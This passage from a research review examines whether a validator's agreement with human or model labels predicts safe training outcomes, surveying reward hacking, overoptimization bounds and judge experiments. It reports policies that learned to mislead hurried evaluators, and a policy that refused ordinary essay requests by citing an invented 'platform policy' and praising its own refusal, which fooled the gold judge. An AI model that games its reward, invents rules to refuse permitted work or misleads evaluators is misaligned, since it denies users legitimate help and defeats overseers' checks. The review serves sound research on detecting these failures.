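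Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique also presented at ICLR. They found problems in the study's code while trying to build on it. The training software cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 each. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give convincing answers.

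The critics reran the training with the general reward model, but gave both it and the policy the full story, switched to a newer language model and made smaller changes to the set-up. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the full story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text.

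Wen's team replied to the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, in a version posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that truncation is common outside the largest companies, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. The critics answer that the original paper doesn't mention either choice, although both probably enlarge the effect.

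The critics are right that the reading results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. But they reran only one of the three set-ups, and they did not repeat the human evaluation. In programming, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics themselves would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of the effect there. The results still support a narrower finding, that training against a reward that cannot check the facts can produce errors that hurried people also miss. Many validators grade answers without seeing any source. Bhattarai and colleagues' judge read the source passage, which gave it some protection against such errors.

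### When several labels are defensible

A human label can also be one of several reasonable ones. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what they call rating indeterminacy, where the rating criteria allow more than one valid reading. For example, whether a comment is toxic may depend on the reader's culture.

Most validation studies use forced choice, in which each rater must pick one label. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking for a response set, meaning every label that the rater considers reasonable. In their model, a forced-choice label mixes three things: how the rater understands the item, any slip of attention, and how the rater chooses when more than one label seems right. With two labels and no slips, the share of raters who answer "safe" is

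$$P(\text{safe}) = \theta_{\text{safe}} + f\,\theta_{\text{both}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the share of people who consider only "safe" reasonable, $\theta_{\text{both}}$ is the share who consider both labels reasonable, and $f$ is how often people in the second group answer "safe" when they have to choose.

A reply that explains which household chemicals produce toxic gas when mixed could prevent an accident or help someone cause harm. Suppose 35% of raters accept only "safe" as a label for it, 25% accept only "unsafe", and 40% accept both. If that last group answers "safe" nine times out of ten, 71% of all raters call the reply safe. If the group answers "safe" one time in ten, the figure is 39%, and the majority label changes to "unsafe" even though no rater's view of the reply has changed.

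Agreement with human raters can mislead researchers who are choosing a validator when some outputs have more than one defensible label. A judge loses agreement if it resolves these cases differently from the raters, even if it detects the same ambiguity. If it resolves them as the raters do, its agreement rises, which can hide mistakes on outputs that have only one defensible label. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their alternative selected.

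Their alternative uses response sets, in which raters give every label they find reasonable. In the chemicals example, 65% of raters accept "unsafe", whichever label they would pick if forced to choose one. A developer can decide how to use that figure, for instance by withholding reward from any output that more than half of the raters would accept as unsafe. Adding a "maybe" option also works if raters know to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable.

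Hiring more raters averages out random slips but does not remove indeterminacy. A stricter written policy can appear to remove it. If the policy tells raters to answer "unsafe" whenever they are in doubt, $f$ falls to zero and the raters agree with each other more often. The validator may also agree with them more often, but this higher agreement is not new evidence about whether the chemicals reply would hurt someone.

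### Responding to behaviour and reflecting safety

Some developers have no human labels to compare with. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) considers a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models when no Norwegian safety benchmark exists. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues built a tool, SimpleAudit, that uses one model to question the model under test and another to grade the conversation for severity. They validate it in three steps.

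1. It should separate a safety-trained model from a copy whose refusals researchers have disabled. With the more capable questioners and judges, the AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00.
2. The scores should depend more on the model under test than on the questioner or the judge. The model under test had a partial η² (a measure of how much variation a factor explains) of 0.52, against 0.28 for the questioner and 0.25 for the judge.
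3. Repeated runs should give similar scores. With ten runs, scores settled to within about one point out of 100.

Gautam and colleagues take this as evidence that the instrument responds to the behaviour of the model under test, but not that a higher score means greater safety in Norwegian public services. To defend that second claim, people with local expertise would have to examine the scenarios and the grading rules.

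An instrument that only counted refusals could probably pass all three steps, because the first compares a model that refuses with a copy that doesn't. But using it as a reward would train a model to refuse people who ask about their benefits. Similarly, high agreement with human labels shows that a validator responds to roughly what the raters respond to, but not whether the raters were looking at what hurts users.

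### What imperfect labels can still reveal

People don't need to be reliable to expose a validator's errors, as long as they err on different outputs than the validator does. Simple arithmetic shows how much this condition matters.

A developer cannot tell from a human reader's overall accuracy how useful the reader will be for catching a validator's errors. Suppose a sample contains 100 harmful outputs, of which the validator passes 50 and the reader misses 30. If the two err independently, the reader catches, on average, 35 of the validator's 50 false passes. If all 30 of the reader's misses are among those 50, the reader catches only 20. If none are, the reader catches all 50. The reader's overall accuracy is the same in all three cases.

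People also flag acceptable outputs by mistake. When a person and the validator disagree, either could be wrong, so the output needs closer inspection, as Gupta and Tanwisuth's review showed.

A validator's errors are likely to differ from human errors when it rewards something that people find plainly bad. Wen and colleagues describe an older summarisation model that learned to score well on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, by writing barely readable text. Anyone who read a few summaries could see the problem. If a reward model has instead learned from the same kind of people who later check the outputs, its errors are likely to coincide with theirs. If confident rhetoric sways those people, the reward model may learn to reward it, and both will then overrate outputs that use it.

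The overlap can also grow during training. In the reading task with the task-specific reward model, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. A developer who measured the evaluators' reliability only on outputs from before training would have expected them to catch far more errors afterwards than they did.

People's errors are more likely to differ from the validator's when they have time and information that it lacks. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five readers with no time limit provided the correct answers, which exposed errors that three-minute readers had accepted. But extra time would not help a pharmacist who reads the ibuprofen reply without knowing about the lithium, because that fact is not in the conversation.

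## Why agreement before training does not bound the result of training

Premise 3 of the argument from agreement is that the validator will still agree with people on the outputs that training produces. An agreement study done before training cannot establish this, because it measures agreement only on the distribution of outputs it sampled from, and training changes that distribution.

### The distribution behind an agreement figure

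Suppose people label outputs drawn from a distribution $D$, and their labels are correct, as premise 2 requires. If $V(y)$ is the validator's verdict on an output $y$ and $H(y)$ is the human label, then

$$\text{agreement}(V, D) = P_{y \sim D}\,[\,V(y) = H(y)\,]$$

A validator's agreement rate with people depends on the distribution $D$ on which it is measured. For example, SciIntBench's main judge agreed with people less often on covert requests than overall. Training replaces $D$ with the distribution of the trained policy, which does not yet exist when researchers measure agreement.

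The change can be extreme. For example, a validator might judge every reply correctly except harmful replies written in one unusual style, which it always passes.

| Kind of reply | Share of test outputs | Share after training | Validator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 0% | pass |
| Harmful, ordinary style | 19.5% | 0% | reject |
| Harmful, unusual style | 0.5% | 100% | pass |

The validator agrees with people on 99.5% of the test outputs, and Cohen's kappa is 0.98. If a policy learns to write only in the unusual style, all of its replies are harmful and all are rewarded, so the validator agrees with people on none of them.

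This policy uses the style 200 times as often as the test set did, so the validator's error rate is 200 times as high. More generally, for a policy $\pi$,

$$P_{y \sim \pi}[V \neq H] \;\le\; \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{D(y)} \times P_{y \sim D}[V \neq H]$$

An agreement study measures the second factor on the right. The first depends on the policy that training produces, and it has no upper limit if that policy can write outputs that are not in the test set. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a similar result for graded scores and shows that the worst case is as bad as the product of the two factors.

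Other analyses replace the largest ratio with an average one, usually called a coverage coefficient. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes it as an amplification factor for the reward model's error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes that the judge's error is bounded if its scores are, but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), every learning method has a worst-case true reward for which its loss is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient and $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error. In the example, $C$ is 200 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, so $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ is 1, the full range of the score.

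Training will not necessarily end up in the unusual style, because a safe reply that passes earns as much as a harmful one that passes in that style. Training will favour the style if the validator scores it higher than safe replies, or if the policy can shift to it more easily when moving away from replies that the validator rejects. The 99.5% figure does not measure either condition.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which trains policies for creative writing, treats agreement on pairs of human-written stories as a different measurement from agreement on pairs from a policy that changes during training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automated verifiers for robots, reports that agreement and improvement in the trained policy diverge most when the verifier supplies the reward. It adds that researchers rarely report both for the same verifier.

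### When a small error guarantees a good policy

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked when a small error on test data is enough to guarantee a good policy. They measure how good a policy is by its regret, which compares its average true reward $J(\pi)$ with the best and worst that any policy could earn:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

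Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A developer picks a permitted error $\varepsilon$ and a tolerated regret $L$. The data distribution $D$ is safe if, for every reward model and every policy, the third statement below follows from the first two.

1. The reward model's average error on $D$ is at most $\varepsilon$, as a fraction of the true reward's range.
2. The policy is optimal for that reward model.
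3. The policy's regret is below $L$.

Fluri and colleagues call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model satisfies the first statement but its optimal policy has high regret. With pass/fail scores, the average error is the rate of disagreement, so the validator in the example has an error of 0.005. A policy that is optimal for it has a regret of 1.

Their first theorem shows that if $D$ gives every possible output some probability, then for any tolerated regret, a small enough error makes $D$ safe. Every output counts towards the average error, so as that average shrinks, the reward model has to resemble the true reward everywhere, and eventually both have the same best policies.

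The difficulty is how small the error must be. Fluri and colleagues prove that $D$ is safe if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range}\,J}{\text{range}\,R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards in tasks with several steps. The minimum is the probability of the rarest combination of situation $s$ and action $a$. In a one-step problem with a single prompt, $\gamma$ is 0, the two ranges are equal, and the minimum is the probability of the rarest output. If that output has a probability of one in a million and the tolerated regret is 0.1, the error must be below

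$$0.707 \times 0.000001 \times 0.1 \approx 0.00000007$$

or about 7 in 100 million. On a pass/fail scale, this is an agreement of 99.999993%. To establish it with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 42 million outputs without finding one disagreement.

The rarest output matters because even a large error on it adds little to the average error. A reward model can make a policy prefer an output that is 0.1 worse than the best one only if it overrates the worse output, underrates the best one, or both, by a total of 0.1. If the worse output makes up a millionth of the test data, overrating it by 0.1 adds only one ten-millionth to the average error. Fluri and colleagues show that their bound is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the best possible, so a better proof could not improve it much.

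One in a million is also a high probability for a particular reply from a language model. If a model chooses between two equally likely options at every token, each possible 20-token reply has about that probability, and each possible 200-token reply has a probability below $10^{-60}$.

The negative result starts from a fixed permitted error $\varepsilon$. The distribution $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and its outputs have a total probability below $\varepsilon$ in the test data. This is because a reward model can be wrong about all of those outputs and still keep its average error under $\varepsilon$. In a summary on LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that learns to answer dangerous questions with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers would hardly ever appear in the reward model's training data, so overrating them would barely raise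 its error.

Collecting more varied data does not necessarily solve this. Suppose the permitted error is 1% and there are a hundred harmful styles that do not overlap. Their shares of the data cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one style must make up 1% or less of whatever data the developer collects. Fluri and colleagues prove that in such cases no distribution is safe. Different languages, ciphers and formats could plausibly supply a hundred styles.

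Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting distribution does not restore the guarantee either. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of the negative result for training with a KL penalty. It applies if every prompt has at least one bad reply that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. They expect real language models to meet this condition.

Their argument for penalised training allows the reward model to give rare outputs very large scores, but many validators have a fixed scale. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, the optimal policy can multiply an output's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.1$ that is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million output can rise to at most about 2%. This bound does not limit an output that starts at 0.5%, because 22,000 times 0.5% is more than 100%.

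Fluri and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. A single badly wrong reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely ordinary training is to produce that model. Deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they leave open how much this mechanism contributes to the problems seen in practice. Their results therefore show that high agreement does not guarantee a safe policy, but not that a policy trained on a well-validated reward will usually turn out badly.

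### Rare outputs in a training run of limited length

The second statement in the definition assumes that training finds the optimal policy. Real runs stop much earlier, which makes very rare outputs less dangerous. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy trained on a flawed reward with one trained on the true reward. If the two rewards differ only on outputs that the starting policy is very unlikely to write, the two policies stay close for a limited training time. An output's effect on the update is proportional to its current probability, so a very rare output becomes more likely only slowly, even if its score is far too high.

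The guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. For the two policies to stay within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$, the outputs in question need a starting probability of at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error in the reward and $B$ is a bound on the size of the features that describe each output. With $\Delta$ and $B$ both equal to 1 and a tolerated distance of 0.01, the limit is about one in a million for $T = 1$ and 4 in 100 billion for $T = 2$. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy that answers a single prompt and follows exact gradients, so these figures only illustrate how the limit shrinks.

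Together, the two analyses suggest that the most dangerous outputs are rare enough for the agreement study to miss but common enough for training to find. If the starting policy uses a harmful style once in 10,000 replies, a study of 500 outputs has a 95% chance of missing it. But a training run that scores 2,048 outputs at every step, as Bhattarai and colleagues' run did, will draw it about 20 times in the first 100 steps. If the validator overrates the style, each draw makes the policy more likely to use it again.

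A validator can also remain accurate as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge that graded answers to questions with a known key slightly underrated the policy throughout 100 steps of training.

### Correlated proxies and the penalty for distance

A bound that depends on the rarest output is useless for language models. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a more practical bound from how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. They argue that designers choose a proxy reward because it seems to track the true goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, measured on the starting policy's behaviour, is $r > 0$. This definition does not restrict how the two rewards relate on behaviour that the starting policy never produces.

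Reward hacking, by their definition, occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. This definition is narrower than the usual one, because it does not count a policy whose score rises while its quality stays the same. But it excludes rewards that were never related to the goal, and it gives a clear threshold for failure.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with that goal in ordinary driving. A policy trained on average speed learned to park cars across the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

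Their theorem limits how much damage such a policy can do. Let $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{proxy}}$ be the gains in average true reward and average proxy reward when a new policy $\pi$ replaces the starting policy $\pi_0$. Each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under $\pi_0$. Then

$$g_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{g_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}}{r}$$

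The right side is the gain in the proxy minus an allowance for undeserved gains. The allowance grows with the chi-squared distance $\chi^2$, which for a single reply is the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y) - 1$ over the new policy's outputs. The theorem applies only if the starting policy could have written everything the new policy writes.

Since $r$ is fixed, the bound gives the training objective of maximising the proxy, in standard deviations, minus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of the distance. A stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty because $r^2$ is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward accounts for. The policy can raise the proxy without real improvement only through the remaining share, $1 - r^2$. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.44 for 0.9 and 0.14 for 0.99. For a perfect correlation it is zero, and the policy can move any distance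 within what the starting policy could already write.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) sharpens the bound by deriving the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. The invented validator illustrates both bounds. If the test outputs came from the starting policy, the validator's correlation with the truth is 0.984, and one standard deviation of true safety is 40 percentage points. The table compares the policy that writes only in the unusual style with a moderate policy that raises the share of safe replies from 80% to 90% and leaves the unusual style at 0.5% of replies.

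| Policy | Chi-squared distance | Real change in safety | Original bound | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style only | 199 | −2.00 | −2.03 | −2.00 |
| Moderate | 0.06 | +0.25 | +0.21 | +0.247 |

The changes and bounds are in standard deviations. For the moderate policy, a developer who knew only the validator's scores, the correlation and the distance could be sure that safety had improved. For the extreme policy, the bounds allow for a disastrous fall in safety, which does occur.

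The guarantee depends on knowing $r$, which in practice is estimated from the same kind of sample as an agreement figure. A sample of 500 outputs has an 8% chance of containing no replies in the unusual style. The measured correlation would then be 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. For a style that appears once in 10,000 replies, the chance of missing it is 95%. Liu and colleagues also point out that the correlation puts no lower limit on the true reward for outputs the starting policy never produces.

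The choice of distance matters too. The usual KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while the chi-squared distance grows with the ratio itself. The policy that writes only in the unusual style has a KL distance of 5.3 and a chi-squared distance of 199. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expect the chi-squared penalty to better keep a policy away from strange outputs. In their language-model experiment, though, its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between training runs.

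For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend measuring how much the policies differ in the situations they reach, as well as in the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on differences in individual actions would have been very small.

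### Ranking replies to the same prompt

The bounds above pool all outputs, but GRPO compares replies to the same prompt. A validator's scores can correlate well with human judgements over the whole pool and still be poor for this comparison.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, splits the score $S_{x,i}$ of reply $i$ to prompt $x$ into two parts:

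$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

The first part, $\mu_x$, is the average score for the prompt, and $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ is the reply's difference from that average. Some prompts get good replies from almost any model, and others get bad ones. If a judge gives higher scores on the first kind of prompt, its scores will correlate with human scores even if it cannot tell which replies to the same prompt are better. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so $\mu_x$ cancels out and only $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ affects training.

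Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four replies each. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over all replies but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Picking the reply with the highest score achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. The judge identified the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

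Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two thirds of pairs of replies to the same prompt got identical scores. Suppose four replies have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. In GRPO, all four replies would have an advantage of zero, so the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

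Adding easy comparisons can hide a judge's weakness at separating similar replies. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful reply to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge had become no better at separating the similar ones. Many safety validations mix blatant violations with plain refusals, which could inflate their agreement with human judgement in the same way. A policy that has already had safety training mostly produces replies that resemble each other, and the reward has to separate those.

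In one test on 7,000 pairs of replies, asking the judge to compare the two directly, instead of scoring each alone, raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four replies and a limited budget. Recalibrating the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the quality of the selected replies, because it mostly preserved the order of the replies.

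Landesberg selected among finished replies and did not train a model, so applying the result to training is an inference, though a fairly safe one for GRPO.

### Enough variation to learn from

Even a perfect ranking is not sufficient, because policy-gradient methods also use the size of the differences between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's replies to one prompt:

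$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

If the variance is low, the policy's likely replies all score about the same, so changing their probabilities hardly affects the average reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for any given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance to the power of $-1/3$. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it gives one good reply a high enough score.

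They tested the theory by training a small language model, using a high-quality reward model's scores as the true reward. They moved the true scores closer together without changing their order, which gave a reward with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.111. A learned reward model ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Training on the less accurate reward improved true quality faster. In the first few epochs (passes through the prompts), training on learned rewards improved true quality more than training on the true reward did.

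This advantage did not last with longer training, as true quality under the learned rewards levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. High variance speeds up learning of whatever the reward favours, even when the reward is wrong, so accuracy is still needed. After one epoch, the average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true quality better than either did alone.

GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. This enlarges small differences, including random noise, but cannot separate replies with identical scores. *CogEvol* (2026), a paper on generating interactive learning pages, reports that its judge's scores bunched at the top of the scale. The policy had nothing to learn from until the developers rewrote the judge's instructions.

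Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the validator. A safety classifier that only separates full compliance from everything else gives a useful signal to a model that often complies with harmful requests, but almost none to a model that already refuses plainly harmful requests and sometimes includes a dangerous detail. Razin and colleagues prove that different starting policies can need different reward models, and their experiments with several language models support this. A developer who relies on another team's agreement figure may therefore choose a validator that is a poor reward for their own model.

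Low reward variance is less dangerous than a false pass because it leaves the policy roughly unchanged. But it still means that a validator's agreement with human judgement doesn't show that training will make the policy safer.

### How well accuracy has predicted the result

These theoretical gaps would matter less if accurate validators nearly always produced better policies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied how trained models mislead readers, provided early evidence on this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They made ten reward models of varying quality by randomly flipping different shares of the training labels. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and compared the other nine with it.

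Reward models' accuracy on a standard test set had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome when they only picked the best of several finished replies, and 0.61 when they trained the policy. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. Flipped labels are random mistakes, so this is a milder test than systematic mistakes would be.

Wen, Lou and colleagues found that measuring accuracy on replies from the model they were about to train did not consistently improve the prediction, which seems to count against the emphasis on distributions. Razin and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models with high accuracy on a public dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own outputs worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. The two results are compatible if the starting policy's outputs are sometimes a better sample than a public dataset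 but still differ from the outputs that training produces. Wen, Lou and colleagues improved the prediction more dependably by testing several replies to each prompt instead of two, which fits Landesberg's point about ranking within prompts.

In later experiments, Shang and colleagues found that ranking accuracy was a weaker predictor of the gain in true quality. They trained four language models with each of 13 public reward models, and accuracy's correlation with the gain was less than 0.4. In some settings the correlation was negative.

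Shang and colleagues attribute this to ranking accuracy counting every mistake equally, although some mistakes do no harm. If a validator scores a bad reply above a good one, but both fall below the policy's current average score, training will usually make both less likely. A mistake can even speed up learning when the validator underrates mediocre replies that the policy already writes often, because the policy could otherwise settle on them and take a very long time to discover better ones. When Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes below the policy's average score, it usually predicted the outcome better, but its correlation with the gain also stayed below 0.4.

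## Experiments that trained models against validators of known agreement

The public reward models that Shang and colleagues compared differ in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of their accuracy. Controlled experiments reduce this problem. Researchers measure how closely several validators agree with a chosen standard, train policies against them, and score the policies by the same standard.

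### A gold score that rises and then falls

In such experiments, a model often stands in for human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this method at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, which were used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The smaller models then supplied the reward for training a policy, while the gold model was used only to evaluate it.

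During training, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score since the start of training, and $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the general rate of improvement, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7, and beyond 7.4 the policy is worse than it was before training. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to 4.5.

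Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so a policy could train against them for longer and reach a higher peak. But the curve eventually turns down for any positive $\beta$.

Random errors alone probably do not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward were the gold score plus certain well-behaved kinds of independent noise, a higher reward would always bring a higher gold score, though the gold score would rise by less than the reward. A falling gold score therefore suggests unusual noise or systematic errors. A KL penalty did not help in their set-up. The gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was about the same with or without the penalty, so adding it had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

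Using GPT-4's preferences as the standard, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The curve is less useful for deciding how many labels to collect, because Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

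### Similar agreement, opposite outcomes

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language-model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (This is not the team that sharpened the correlation bound.) Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored replies from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train judges built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

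Some judges were trained to output a score directly, and others to write out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges were trained by distillation, imitating the gold judge's written reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Two were trained only by reinforcement learning, without access to the gold judge's reasoning.

The team measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. They then used the judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

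| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gold judge | Result under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.82 | reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.72 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.10 | reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.99 | reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | high scores |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | high scores |

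Nearly all of the policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward from the judge that trained them. A judge's agreement did not predict how the gold judge would score its policies. The 14B judge with rubrics, which the gold judge had written for each prompt, had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies still hacked it. The distilled 4B judge's agreement was almost four points lower, yet its policies scored well with the gold judge. An 8B judge at 85.99 and a 4B judge at 85.94 had opposite results. The paper also prints 85.99 for another 8B judge, so one of those entries could be a copying error, but the two 4B reasoning judges also had opposite results, with agreement less than a point apart.

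Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential. It was not sufficient, however. Policies trained against a 1.7B reasoning judge got worse scores from the gold judge as training went on, though the decline was less severe than for policies trained against a 1.7B judge without reasoning. The length of the reasoning also mattered. An 8B judge that learned from much shorter reasoning had an agreement of 79.88, and policies trained against it showed more severe reward hacking than those trained against a judge with medium-length reasoning. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking, which occurred at all four weights the team tried with the 14B judge and a Llama policy.

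The high scores in the last two rows were misleading. Gold scores had risen slowly for roughly the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so the team read some outputs. The Llama policy trained against the distilled 4B judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it answered that a "platform policy" forbade writing text. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. All 100 outputs the team inspected followed this strategy.

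The gold judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9, although its instructions were to look for text crafted to win a high score and rate it very poorly. The team rewrote the instructions several times and added rules aimed at this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared each reply with one from a baseline model on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, and 39.1% on hard prompts. The two Qwen policies did not do as well. In a variant where the training judge compared pairs of replies, another Llama policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It inserted extra requirements into its replies and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own.

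Agreement in this experiment always means agreement with a model. Nobody collected human labels on the judges' training data or measured how often the judges matched people, so the table cannot show how a validator with a given level of human agreement would behave. It does show that two validators can match the same standard about equally well on existing replies but train a policy toward different behaviour.

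The distilled judges plausibly copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so outputs that fooled them also fooled the gold judge. If so, the last two rows are also cases of reward hacking, which the gold judge could not detect. People who read the outputs found the problem because they do not share this weakness. GPT-4.1's verdicts show that a second automated judge might not have found it.

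### Discrimination and the depth of hacking

An experiment on a task with an answer key does not need a gold judge, which could itself be fooled. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, so it could count the wrong answers that a judge accepted. It used GRPO to train two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges in 12 combinations. Each judge was given the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was right. None of the judges had been specially trained for the task.

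The table gives each judge's AUC, measured before training, for separating correct answers from wrong ones. The next two columns compare the policy's answers to 200 held-out problems before training and after 150 steps.

| Policy | Judge | AUC | Answers accepted by the judge | Answers actually correct | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
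| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
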